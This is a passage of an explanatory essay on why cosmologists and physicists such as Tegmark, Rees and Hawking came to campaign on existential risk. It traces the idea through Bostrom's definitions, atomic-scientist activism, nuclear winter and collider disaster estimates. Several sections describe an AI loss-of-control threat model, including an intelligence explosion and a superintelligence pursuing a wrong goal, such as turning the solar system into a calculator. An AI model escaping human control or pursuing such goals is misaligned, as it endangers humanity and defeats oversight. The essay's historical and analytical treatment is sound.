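# Why physicists took up existential risk from advanced technology and founded bodies such as the Future of Life Institute

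## Who are these physicists, and what do they mean by existential risk?

From the early 2000s on, a small number of cosmologists and theoretical physicists devoted much of their public effort to warning that human technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), could end civilisation or cripple it permanently. The best known are Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and two Cambridge scientists, Martin Rees and the late Stephen Hawking. Rees helped to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. In March 2014, Tegmark, Aguirre and three colleagues founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit whose mission, according to its *About us* page, is to steer powerful technologies away from "extreme, large-scale risks".

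### What the terms mean

The phrase "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by scope and intensity. The scope is personal, local or global, depending on whether the harm would fall on one person, a country or group, or everybody. The intensity is endurable if people can recover from the harm or at least learn to live with it, and terminal if the harm kills them or cripples them beyond recovery. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom called a risk existential if it is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

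Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) redefined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" matters because humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains. If humanity lasted until then, it would have suffered no catastrophe that anyone could have chosen to prevent. The word "desirable" means that a future in which technology reaches its peak but the result is worthless does not fulfil that potential. Both versions of the definition refer to intelligent life that began on Earth rather than to *Homo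 sapiens* specifically, so if our descendants altered themselves until biologists classed them as a new species, that alone would not be a catastrophe on Bostrom's account.

Existential risk differs from global catastrophic risk, which is a risk of very great worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover. A nuclear war that killed most people would be the worst event in recorded history, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors' descendants never rebuilt, perhaps because earlier generations had burnt the coal and oil that were easy to reach. Bostrom thought in 2013 that we might expect humanity to recover even from a complete collapse, and that anybody who predicts a permanent one therefore needs to explain what would prevent recovery. He was firmer that a smaller war, such as a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, would not be an existential catastrophe.

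A permanent worldwide tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe even if no more people died than usual, because humanity would have lost for good the chance of anything better. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry, a reference page on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, gives this example alongside extinction. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted only ten years as an endurable risk, because people could recover from it. The tyrannies he counted as existential were ones that could last for good: a world government that surveillance or mind control had made immune to revolt, or the rule of a few people who controlled the first superhuman AI and could choose its goals.

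Bostrom's reason for giving recovery so much weight comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He saw a far bigger one between the two wars, because only extinction would end human history. Bostrom calculated that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, there is room for about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

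That sum assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts equally whether or not the person exists yet. Bostrom stated both assumptions, and many philosophers reject them. Much of the case for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority now, rests on this kind of arithmetic. But people who aren't longtermists can still fear extinction, because it would also kill everyone now alive.

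Bostrom used "risk" in a subjective sense, in which a danger is real for decision-makers as long as they cannot rule it out. His first man-made example is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some of those involved had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk at the time. In this sense, probabilities are judgments about evidence and can differ from person to person. In 2002 he thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. In 2013 he reported that people who had studied the matter typically put the risk for the century at 10–20%, and warned that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment.

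Most of the later argument concerns AI and uses four more terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as capable as humans across most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence would be far more capable than humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in capability that would follow if each generation of AI systems were better than the last at designing the next. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes.

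The usual form of the worry links these ideas in a sequence. Engineers build AGI, which can then do AI research, since that is itself an intellectual task. This leads to an intelligence explosion that produces a superintelligence, and if its goals are wrong, people lose control. The machine need not be malicious. In an example Bostrom gave in 2002, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Each step in the sequence is open to dispute. For instance, one can accept that AGI is possible but doubt that it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

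### The people

Max Tegmark was born in Stockholm in 1967, and at school he volunteered for a Swedish peace society that campaigned for nuclear disarmament. He made his name in precision cosmology, which uses large sets of measurements to pin down the age, contents and shape of the universe. He developed methods for analysing three-dimensional maps of galaxies and the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. In 1998 he, Daniel Eisenstein and Wayne Hu proposed using a pattern in the spacing of galaxies as a standard ruler: cosmologists know how long the pattern should be, so they can work out its distance from its apparent size. According to MIT's *Max Tegmark* profile, his first 25 years of research were mainly on cosmology and quantum information. In the 2010s he turned to the "physics of intelligence", which applies the methods of physics to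 brains and AI. He chairs the Future of Life Institute.

Anthony Aguirre took his doctorate in astronomy at Harvard with a thesis on dust between the galaxies. He then worked on inflation, the hypothesis that the universe expanded enormously in the first tiny fraction of a second, and on what it implies about regions of space that nobody can observe. Silicon Flatirons' *Anthony Aguirre*, a profile from a technology policy centre in Colorado, also lists black holes and the foundations of quantum and statistical mechanics among his research topics. He and Tegmark wrote together on quantum mechanics in an infinite universe, and before FLI they founded the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds research in fundamental physics. Aguirre also co-founded Metaculus, a website where people publish and score forecasts. He is now FLI's president and chief executive, according to the Future of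 Life Institute's *Our people* page.

Martin Rees, born in 1942, belongs to an older generation and has held much higher offices. He was Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025 and president of the Royal Society from 2005 to 2010, and he sits in the House of Lords. He was among the first to propose that enormous black holes power quasars, the extremely bright centres of some distant galaxies, and he later worked on gamma-ray bursts and the formation of the first stars. In 2003 he published *Our Final Century*, a book on the dangers that technology would bring in the next hundred years. *Martin Rees*, a profile on Edge, a website for scientists' essays, traces his part in founding CSER to the concerns he has held since that book.

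Stephen Hawking (1942–2018), like Rees, did his doctorate under the Cambridge cosmologist Dennis Sciama. His most famous result, from 1974, is that black holes should give off faint radiation and slowly evaporate. Until then, physicists had thought that nothing could escape them. He founded a centre for theoretical cosmology at Cambridge in 2007 but no institute for existential risk. He contributed to the cause by writing and speaking to a larger audience than any other physicist of his time could reach.

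Frank Wilczek is a particle physicist and the only one of the five with a Nobel Prize. He shared it in 2004 with David Gross and David Politzer for showing that the strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons, grows weaker as the quarks come closer together. In 2014, Wilczek, Hawking, Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed a newspaper article about the dangers of AI.

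Russell is the exception among them because AI is his field. He teaches at Berkeley and wrote, with Peter Norvig, the textbook that a large share of the world's AI students have learned from. Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when his 2002 paper appeared, and he directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from 2005 until Oxford closed it in 2024.

The other three founders of FLI are Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Krakovna trained as a statistician and became a research scientist at DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark, was a doctoral student at Boston University when FLI began and later did postdoctoral research at Tufts.

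Tallinn is harder to classify. He is an Estonian programmer who helped build the file-sharing service Kazaa and then Skype, and he used the money to become an investor and donor. He co-founded both CSER and FLI. He has a degree in theoretical physics from the University of Tartu, with a thesis on crossing interstellar distances using warps in space-time. The Faraday Institute's *Jaan Tallinn* profile dates the degree to 1996. His own CV, on the website of the university's foundation (Tartu Ülikooli Sihtasutus' *Jaan Tallinn*), gives 1990–2000 and shows that he developed computer games for most of that decade. So he studied physics but never made a living from it. He has also had closer ties to the AI industry than any of the professional physicists. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, lists him as a former director of DeepMind.

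### The puzzle

It isn't obvious why physicists should be prominent here. Many of the scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons after 1945 had built them, and so had both the knowledge and a share of the responsibility. Tegmark, Aguirre, Rees, Hawking and Wilczek did not build AI. Tegmark now publishes on machine learning, but he came to it after about twenty-five years of other work. Their physics, which included work on quasars and the first instants of the universe, also had little bearing on public danger.

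In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark* page, Tegmark briefly explains his own motive. He wrote that AI will become the most powerful technology in history and turn out "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity", and that he wants to tip the balance. An economist or a nurse could hold the same conviction for the same reason, so the statement doesn't explain why a cosmologist came to hold it early and then built an institution around it.

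There are five explanations worth testing, and more than one of them may be true:

- Physicists made the atomic bomb, and later physicists inherited some of the guilt along with the example of colleagues who organised to control it.
- Physicists had practice in estimating the odds of catastrophic accidents, first with the bomb and the atmosphere and later with particle accelerators.
- Cosmologists are used to thinking in billions of years, so that an early end to humanity looks to them like the loss of nearly everything that could have happened.
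- Someone who thinks of a brain as matter processing information will see no reason in principle why a machine could not do the same job better.
- The people concerned belonged to a small network of friends, philosophers and rich donors, through which the worry and the money spread together, and their being physicists may be largely incidental.

The first four explanations appeal to things that a great many physicists share, but only a handful of physicists took up this cause. Anyone who favours one of those four therefore has to explain what set the handful apart. The network explanation easily accounts for the group being small, but its defenders have to explain why so many in the group were cosmologists.

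## What did they take over from the scientists who built the atomic bomb?

The campaign that Rees and Tegmark look back to began inside the bomb project. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who left Germany when Hitler took power, realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. In 1939 he drafted, and Albert Einstein signed, the first famous letter from worried physicists to a head of government. It warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and it helped to start the American bomb programme.

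The scientists who joined the Manhattan Project told themselves that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using an atomic bomb. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that Germany had practically given up on a bomb by 1942, but the American work went on at full speed even after Hitler's defeat. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, Rotblat left in late 1944, when it became clear that the Germans were not close, and no other scientist left for moral reasons. He thought his colleagues stayed largely out of inertia. They had come so far that they wanted to see the bomb finished, and some hoped it would bring a quick end to the war with Japan.

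### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the US government on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory responded within days by setting up a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck. Its members included Szilard and the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the committee's report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). They finished the report on 11 June.

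*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan, mainly because of what would follow after the war. It argued that scientists in other countries knew the physics behind the bomb, so America could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years. Within ten years, other countries might have bombs that weighed less than a ton and could each destroy an urban area. The report's summary describes an arms race as "certain to ensue" once America revealed its weapon, unless there was effective international control. That control would require an agreement based on trust, and a country that had prepared such a weapon in secret and dropped it without warning would find it hard to persuade anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished.

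The committee therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb before any use on civilians. It asked the government to treat the matter as one of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency". Vaynman (2005) quoted that line sixty years later in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment because she thought the plea was still unanswered.

Franck's committee sent the report to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Physicists were divided over it. In mid-June a panel of four senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Szilard then organised a petition, which also failed, and in August American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, well within the ten years. The committee had forecast the race correctly, but it is much less clear that a demonstration could have prevented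 it, since Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the project.

### From Chicago to Pugwash

After Hiroshima, scientists from the project formed several groups, which merged into the Federation of American Scientists. In December 1945 the Chicago scientists launched the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited until he died in 1973. In 1947 the *Bulletin* introduced the Doomsday Clock, set at seven minutes to midnight, with midnight representing catastrophe. Anybody could understand the clock without knowing physics, and newspapers could report each move of the hands.

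The American scientists' first big policy idea was international control. Their debates led to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which proposed a world authority to develop atomic energy for peaceful use. Countries would dispose of all existing bombs after agreeing on an adequate system of control. The United Nations could not agree on the plan, and the arms race began. A smaller British group, the Atomic Scientists' Association, was no more successful. Once Britain decided to make its own bomb, the association's vice-presidents with ties to the establishment blocked almost any statement against nuclear weapons. Rotblat, who was on its executive, thought this had made it useless for influencing policy. The association dissolved in 1959.

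The campaign revived because of the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the United States tested one at Bikini Atoll, and fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard. Rotblat worked out from the radioactivity that the bomb had three stages, with a final round of fission that produced a huge amount of fallout. The US authorities were trying to conceal this. He told the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who broadcast a warning on the BBC that December and then drafted a statement for eminent scientists to sign. Russell received Einstein's signature in April 1955, just after the news of Einstein's death.

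Eleven people signed what became the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Nine of them already had Nobel Prizes, and Russell had also looked for a balance of left and right among the signatories. They wrote as members of the human species, "whose continued existence is in doubt", warning of extinction almost half a century before Bostrom's paper on existential risks. Russell asked Rotblat to chair the press conference in London because he was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project and could answer technical questions about the bomb if reporters asked them.

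The manifesto also called for a conference of scientists, and Cyrus Eaton, a rich industrialist, offered to pay for one at Pugwash, his birthplace in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War met there in July 1957. The organisers thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but the participants agreed on most of the agenda and set up a permanent organisation, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. About 70% of those at the first meeting were physicists. Rotblat thought this helped, because they knew each other's research and trusted each other's honesty, and could carry some of that trust into politics.

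Pugwash had no written constitution, but by firm habit participants spoke for themselves and not for their governments, and the organisers kept journalists out. When Rotblat and Rabinowitch asked British and American scientists what sort of meetings they wanted, most preferred small ones where scientists could clear up their own thinking or work on a political problem then facing governments. Hardly anyone chose large meetings that would issue resolutions to the world. Some gatherings were still large, such as the 1958 rally in Vienna, where nearly 10,000 people came to hear ten speakers.

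The atomic scientists' movement developed most of the methods that later campaigners could copy. It had experts who could explain the danger, open letters signed by famous people, the Doomsday Clock, and private meetings between rivals.

### What the movement achieved

In *Dark Material*, a lecture in Rotblat's memory, Rees (2006) credits Pugwash with giving American and Soviet scientists a way to talk when there were few official channels. He thought these contacts made it easier to agree on the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the later treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Rotblat said that the scientists had no power, but that what came out of a Pugwash conference often went into the official negotiations.

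Both witnesses were partial, since Rotblat had helped to run Pugwash from the start and Rees admired him. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened the American and Soviet governments only a year before the test ban, and voters were worried about fallout. Pugwash plausibly made agreement easier, but neither account shows that the treaties would have failed without it. The Nobel committee evidently thought the work mattered, since it divided the 1995 Peace Prize equally between Rotblat and Pugwash.

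Privacy was useful, but it also made the participants look suspicious. In the 1950s many people in the West took them for communists or dupes. In 1960 the head of the Soviet group, Alexander Topchiev, formally asked Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed this because he saw the congress as propaganda, and his view prevailed. Afterwards Topchiev thanked him privately, because he knew that Pugwash would be useless to Moscow as a channel if the West stopped trusting it.

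The movement failed in its larger aims. The United States used the bomb on cities, no world authority took control of nuclear weapons, and the superpowers went on to build tens of thousands of them. Scientists contributed to this buildup, and many more physicists worked in weapons laboratories than took part in Pugwash. Rees quotes Solly Zuckerman, for many years the British government's chief scientific adviser, who thought that ideas for new weapons originated with scientists and technologists rather than the military.

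### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan published a paper in *Science* warning of what a nuclear war would do to the climate. Their expertise was in atmospheres and planets rather than weapons, and earlier work on dust storms on Mars had helped to suggest the question. They estimated how much smoke and dust a given war would raise, then calculated how much sunlight would still reach the ground and how far the ground would cool. Their one-dimensional model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. For wars of several thousand megatons, it gave light levels of a few per cent of normal and land temperatures of −15 to −25 °C. Even 100 megatons dropped on large cities could keep the land below freezing for months in summer.

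If this was right, a country could destroy itself by striking first, even if the enemy never fired back. In late October, before the journal published the results, Sagan described them in *Parade*, a magazine that came with American Sunday newspapers and had millions of readers. He followed this with an essay for a foreign policy audience in *Foreign Affairs*.

The model used a single column of air, with no winds and no oceans, which store enough heat to soften the cold. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that a three-dimensional model gave milder cooling, more like autumn than winter, and they thought the worst global outcomes very improbable. But in 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found that sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it so high that the cold would last for about a decade. Scientists still disagree about how much soot burning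 cities would send up.

Scientists still discuss nuclear winter, and did so at a meeting of Nobel laureates in Chicago in 2025. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, an essay in The American Conservative, lists it, and Sagan's endorsement of it, among the predicted dooms that made the writer sceptical of warnings about AI, though he adds that his scepticism is weakening. Nuclear winter is a poor reason for that scepticism. It was predicted to follow a nuclear war, and there was no war, so its absence doesn't test the model. Still, he is probably not the only person who counts it as a false alarm, and scientists who warn about AI have to reckon with that.

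### How the example reached Rees and Tegmark

The best evidence of direct influence concerns Rees. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said he was "quite involved" in Pugwash in the 1980s and belonged to Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Through this he got to know Rotblat, Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf. All three had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and afterwards felt obliged to help control what they had made. Rees called them "really great men". He thinks they set an example for any scientist whose field affects society, and that people in microbiology, genetics and artificial intelligence now also share that responsibility. His own institute, CSER, describes Rotblat as one of Rees's heroes.

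Rees's 2006 lecture shows what he took from the atomic scientists before AI became the main subject. He spoke of "existential risks" and ended by calling for "latter-day counterparts" of Rotblat, including biologists, computer experts and environmentalists as well as physicists. Among the new dangers, he worried most about biological and cyber attacks by small groups or even individuals. He mentioned thinking machines only briefly, saying that the futurist Ray Kurzweil should remind us to keep our minds at least ajar. So he had this sense of duty before he applied it to AI.

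Hawking had a public tie to the same tradition. He and Rees both spoke in London in January 2007 at the announcement that the Bulletin had moved its clock. It was the first time the journal had considered climate change, as well as the bomb, in setting the hands (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

Tegmark offers less clear support for the idea that guilt passed down through the profession. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2022) published, he said that physicists are proud of lasers and computers but feel "a lot more guilty" about the world's 13,000 hydrogen bombs, which he said had almost set off an accidental nuclear war about a dozen times. But he was comparing sciences at the time, and he also matched chemists with climate change and computer scientists with social media and killer robots. When the interviewer asked what tied his many projects together, Tegmark began with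 cosmology, saying that 25 years of studying the universe had left him struck by how far humanity is from fulfilling its potential.

His biography also suggests that guilt was not his motive. He campaigned against nuclear weapons as a schoolboy in Sweden, before he had done any work in physics that he could feel guilty about. And in that interview he said he thought biologists had done the best job of drawing red lines. In 1975 molecular biologists held back from some gene-splicing experiments, in a moratorium named after Asilomar, the place in California where FLI held a conference on AI in 2017. FLI's founders were borrowing from biologists as well as from the atomic scientists.

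Rees therefore took up the cause from people he knew, while Tegmark seems to have had the concern first and then found that the history of physics was a good way to talk about it. The bomb does not explain, in either case, why so few of their colleagues took up the cause.

### The old institutions take up AI

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists now covers every man-made threat to human existence, including AI, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. In January 2025 its Science and Security Board moved the Doomsday Clock from 90 to 89 seconds to midnight. The press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025), quotes a board member, Herbert Lin, who asked how far machines should be allowed to support decisions to use nuclear weapons, even if a human always has the last word. The board's full statement, which Countercurrents reprinted in *Closer than ever* (2025),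 also warns that AI might help terrorists or states design biological weapons, and that it makes false information easier to spread and harder to detect.

A year later the board set the clock at 85 seconds, the closest to midnight it has ever been. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) deals with AI in much the same way. It covers armed forces, new pathogens and disinformation, and criticises the Trump administration for revoking an order on AI safety. It calls for the United States, Russia and China to hold talks on AI in their militaries, especially in the command of nuclear weapons. The Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026) discusses AI in more detail and explains that a human in the loop may not be enough, because someone who relies heavily on a system that nobody can see into may simply approve its mistakes. Neither text mentions superintelligence.

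The Nobel laureates who met at the University of Chicago on 14–16 July 2025 took a similar position. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize with Frank Wilczek, and the astronomer Brian Schmidt proposed the assembly. According to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), the hosts included Pugwash, the Bulletin and the university's Existential Risk Laboratory, which the physicist Daniel Holz directs. About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts attended. They issued a declaration on the 80th anniversary of the first atomic test, and UChicago News reported that 13 laureates and 40 experts backed it.

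*The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, has one paragraph on AI. The signatories called its risks "unprecedented and serious" and asked for more human control over nuclear command, more time for leaders to check whether a warning is real, and a rule requiring at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. They closed with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto's appeal to "remember your humanity". Karen Hallberg, the Argentine physicist who is secretary general of Pugwash, founded in 1957, worried that informal talks between scientists of rival powers happen less than they used to.

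The Bulletin's board and the Chicago laureates, then, saw AI mainly as something that makes older dangers worse. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue for this view in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They argue that in a crisis, today's AI systems could overwhelm leaders with information, amplify the blind spots in human judgment and speed up escalation until nobody has time to think. FLI's founders also worry about nuclear weapons, but they treat the loss of control over AI as a catastrophe in its own right, so someone could accept everything the Bulletin's board wrote and still think FLI is wrong about superintelligence.

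Holz, who chaired the Bulletin's board when it set the clock in 2025, has gone further than the board's statements. He called AI an extremely urgent threat and likened it to the Manhattan Project in an American interview, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in September 2026 in *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告* (2026).

### Is AI like the bomb?

The atomic scientists who issued warnings in 1945 had helped build the bomb, whereas the physicists who warned about AI had not built AI. This difference matters less in a comparison with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, because ten of its eleven signatories had not worked on the Manhattan Project either. A philosopher wrote the text, famous scientists lent it their names, the one signatory who had worked on the project could answer technical questions, and a rich man paid for the conference that followed. The 2014 newspaper article on AI had a similar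 division of labour, with three physicists and the AI expert Stuart Russell as its signatories. The similarity does not prove that anyone copied the manifesto, but it does show that eminent outsiders were part of the atomic scientists' tradition from early on.

The real counterparts of the Chicago scientists work in AI companies. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 to warn that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still leads a safety team there, agreed with him and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Coxon thought the companies keep building because they have not really taken in the stakes and are racing to be first. Rotblat had noticed a similar failure to take in the stakes at Los Alamos, where most of his worried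 colleagues stayed, as Hubinger has at Anthropic.

A bigger difference is who owns the technology. One government owned the bomb in 1945, so Franck's committee knew whom to persuade, and a single decision by that government could have changed what happened. It could also lock up anyone who talked, whereas Coxon could resign and post his warnings online. AI companies compete with each other and operate under different governments, and none can stop the rest by stopping itself. Rees saw this difficulty in 2006, speaking about science in general. He said a voluntary halt was harder than it had been for the gene-splicers because there were more researchers and more commercial pressure, and that if one country imposed rules, the most dynamic people and firms would move to another.

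The AI campaigners also have no event like Hiroshima to point to. Nobody could doubt that the bomb worked after August 1945, or doubt the fallout after the Bikini test. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and no established theory lets anyone calculate whether people would lose control of one. The warnings about AI are closer to those about nuclear winter than to the Franck Report, since they too concern an event that has never happened. But they have less support than the nuclear winter warnings, because the climate modellers had well-tested physics to put into their models.

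Of the atomic scientists' ideas, Franck's argument about the arms race applies best to AI. Rivals know the same science, so no lead lasts long, and each has a reason to hurry unless all of them agree to binding limits. The country that won the race for the bomb gained power from it, at least for a few years. But if the fear of losing control of AI is justified, whoever wins a race to superintelligence may lose everything along with the others. That would give rivals a selfish reason to cooperate that the Americans of 1945 did not have, though it can only persuade those who believe the danger is real.

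## How did physicists come to calculate the odds of destroying the Earth?

During the war, physicists on the bomb project had to consider whether an atomic explosion could set the air on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If a bomb made the air around it hot enough, that energy might heat the next layer of air to the same temperature, and the reaction would spread around the world.

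Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation at Los Alamos in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from nuclear reactions with the energy it would lose, because the reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Air loses energy when nuclei pass it to the electrons around them and the electrons radiate it away. The radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. When they did not know a quantity, they chose a value that made the danger look worse, assuming for example that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. The loss still exceeded the gain at every temperature. The margin was thin when the air was extremely hot, but only bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration" could heat it that much, according to the report's summary, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting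 the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

The three were less sure at the end of the report. They could not exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, ruled out a runaway reaction in either the air or the sea. The oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and even then it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite them.

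None of these physicists gave a probability. The famous number comes from Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory during the war. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in a magazine that Compton had decided to stop the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent looked into this story in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) and could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a figure. He asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

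But Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, and Kent concluded that Compton had probably said it. If so, one of the leaders of the bomb project thought a risk of about three in a million of ending the world was the most he could accept to get the bomb.

### Cosmic rays as a test

The next, more exotic danger was vacuum decay. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, as water can be liquid or ice. The state we live in may not be the one with the lowest energy. If it isn't, a violent enough disturbance might tip a tiny region into the lower-energy state, and that region would expand at the speed of light, apparently leaving behind a universe in which nothing could live. Frank Wilczek and Michael Turner discussed this possibility in 1982. A year later, in a *Nature* paper titled "How stable is our vacuum?", Martin Rees and the astrophysicist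 Piet Hut asked whether a new particle accelerator might set it off.

Theory alone could not give a firm answer, because nobody fully understood physics at the energies in question. Hut and Rees looked instead at cosmic rays, fast particles from space that collide with each other and with other matter. Many carry more energy than any accelerator can produce. If such collisions could start vacuum decay, one of them should have done so long ago.

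Physicists counted the collisions that had happened near enough, and long enough ago, for an expanding bubble to have reached us by now. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues put the total at about 10⁴⁷ for collisions like those then planned at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The Brookhaven machine would add about 2 × 10¹¹ over ten years. If each collision had even a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of starting the decay, it would probably have happened already. So the chance that the machine would start the decay is at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

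That figure is an upper bound on the risk, which may well be zero. Hut and Rees could calculate it without knowing whether our vacuum is stable, as long as a collision in space has the same effects as a similar one in a machine. They also assumed that our own survival is good evidence, and this assumption turned out to be a weak point.

### The strangelet scare

In 1999, Brookhaven finished its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. That July, *Scientific American* printed a comment in which Wilczek dismissed the idea that the machine might make black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that he added, "apparently as an afterthought", that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that it might make strangelets. He compared them to ice-nine, a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. He also called a disaster "not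 plausible", but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), his comments set off a surge of media inquiries. Brookhaven's director asked Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself for a report assessing the risk.

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, whereas ordinary nuclei consist of the lighter up and down quarks. Quarks of the same kind cannot all occupy the same low-energy states, so adding a third kind makes more of those states available. If the energy this saves outweighs the extra mass of the strange quarks, strange matter could be more stable than ordinary matter.

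The danger depends almost entirely on the strangelet's electric charge. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in whatever material it landed in. A negative one would attract nuclei, which are positive, and might absorb them and grow. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) calculated in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that at about a third of a billionth of a gram, the lump would be heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth. It might then consume the whole planet and leave a ball about 100 metres in radius.

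Jaffe and his three colleagues listed four conditions that would all have to hold for strangelets to be dangerous. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it must last long enough to do harm, the collider must be able to make one, and the stable form must have negative charge. Specialists thought each unlikely. Theory also suggested that older machines running at lower energies were more likely than RHIC to make strangelets. Sandweiss had led a search at one of these machines, and according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), neither his team nor a similar one at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found any.

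The committee added an argument like that of Hut and Rees. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and about 10²⁸ fast iron nuclei have struck iron on its surface over its lifetime. None of these collisions has turned the Moon into strange matter.

Dar and colleagues found a gap in this reasoning. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, anything it creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet at that speed would almost certainly break up on hitting another nucleus. RHIC collides two beams head-on, so it could produce a slow strangelet with a fair chance of surviving. The Moon's survival might therefore be no evidence that the collider was safe.

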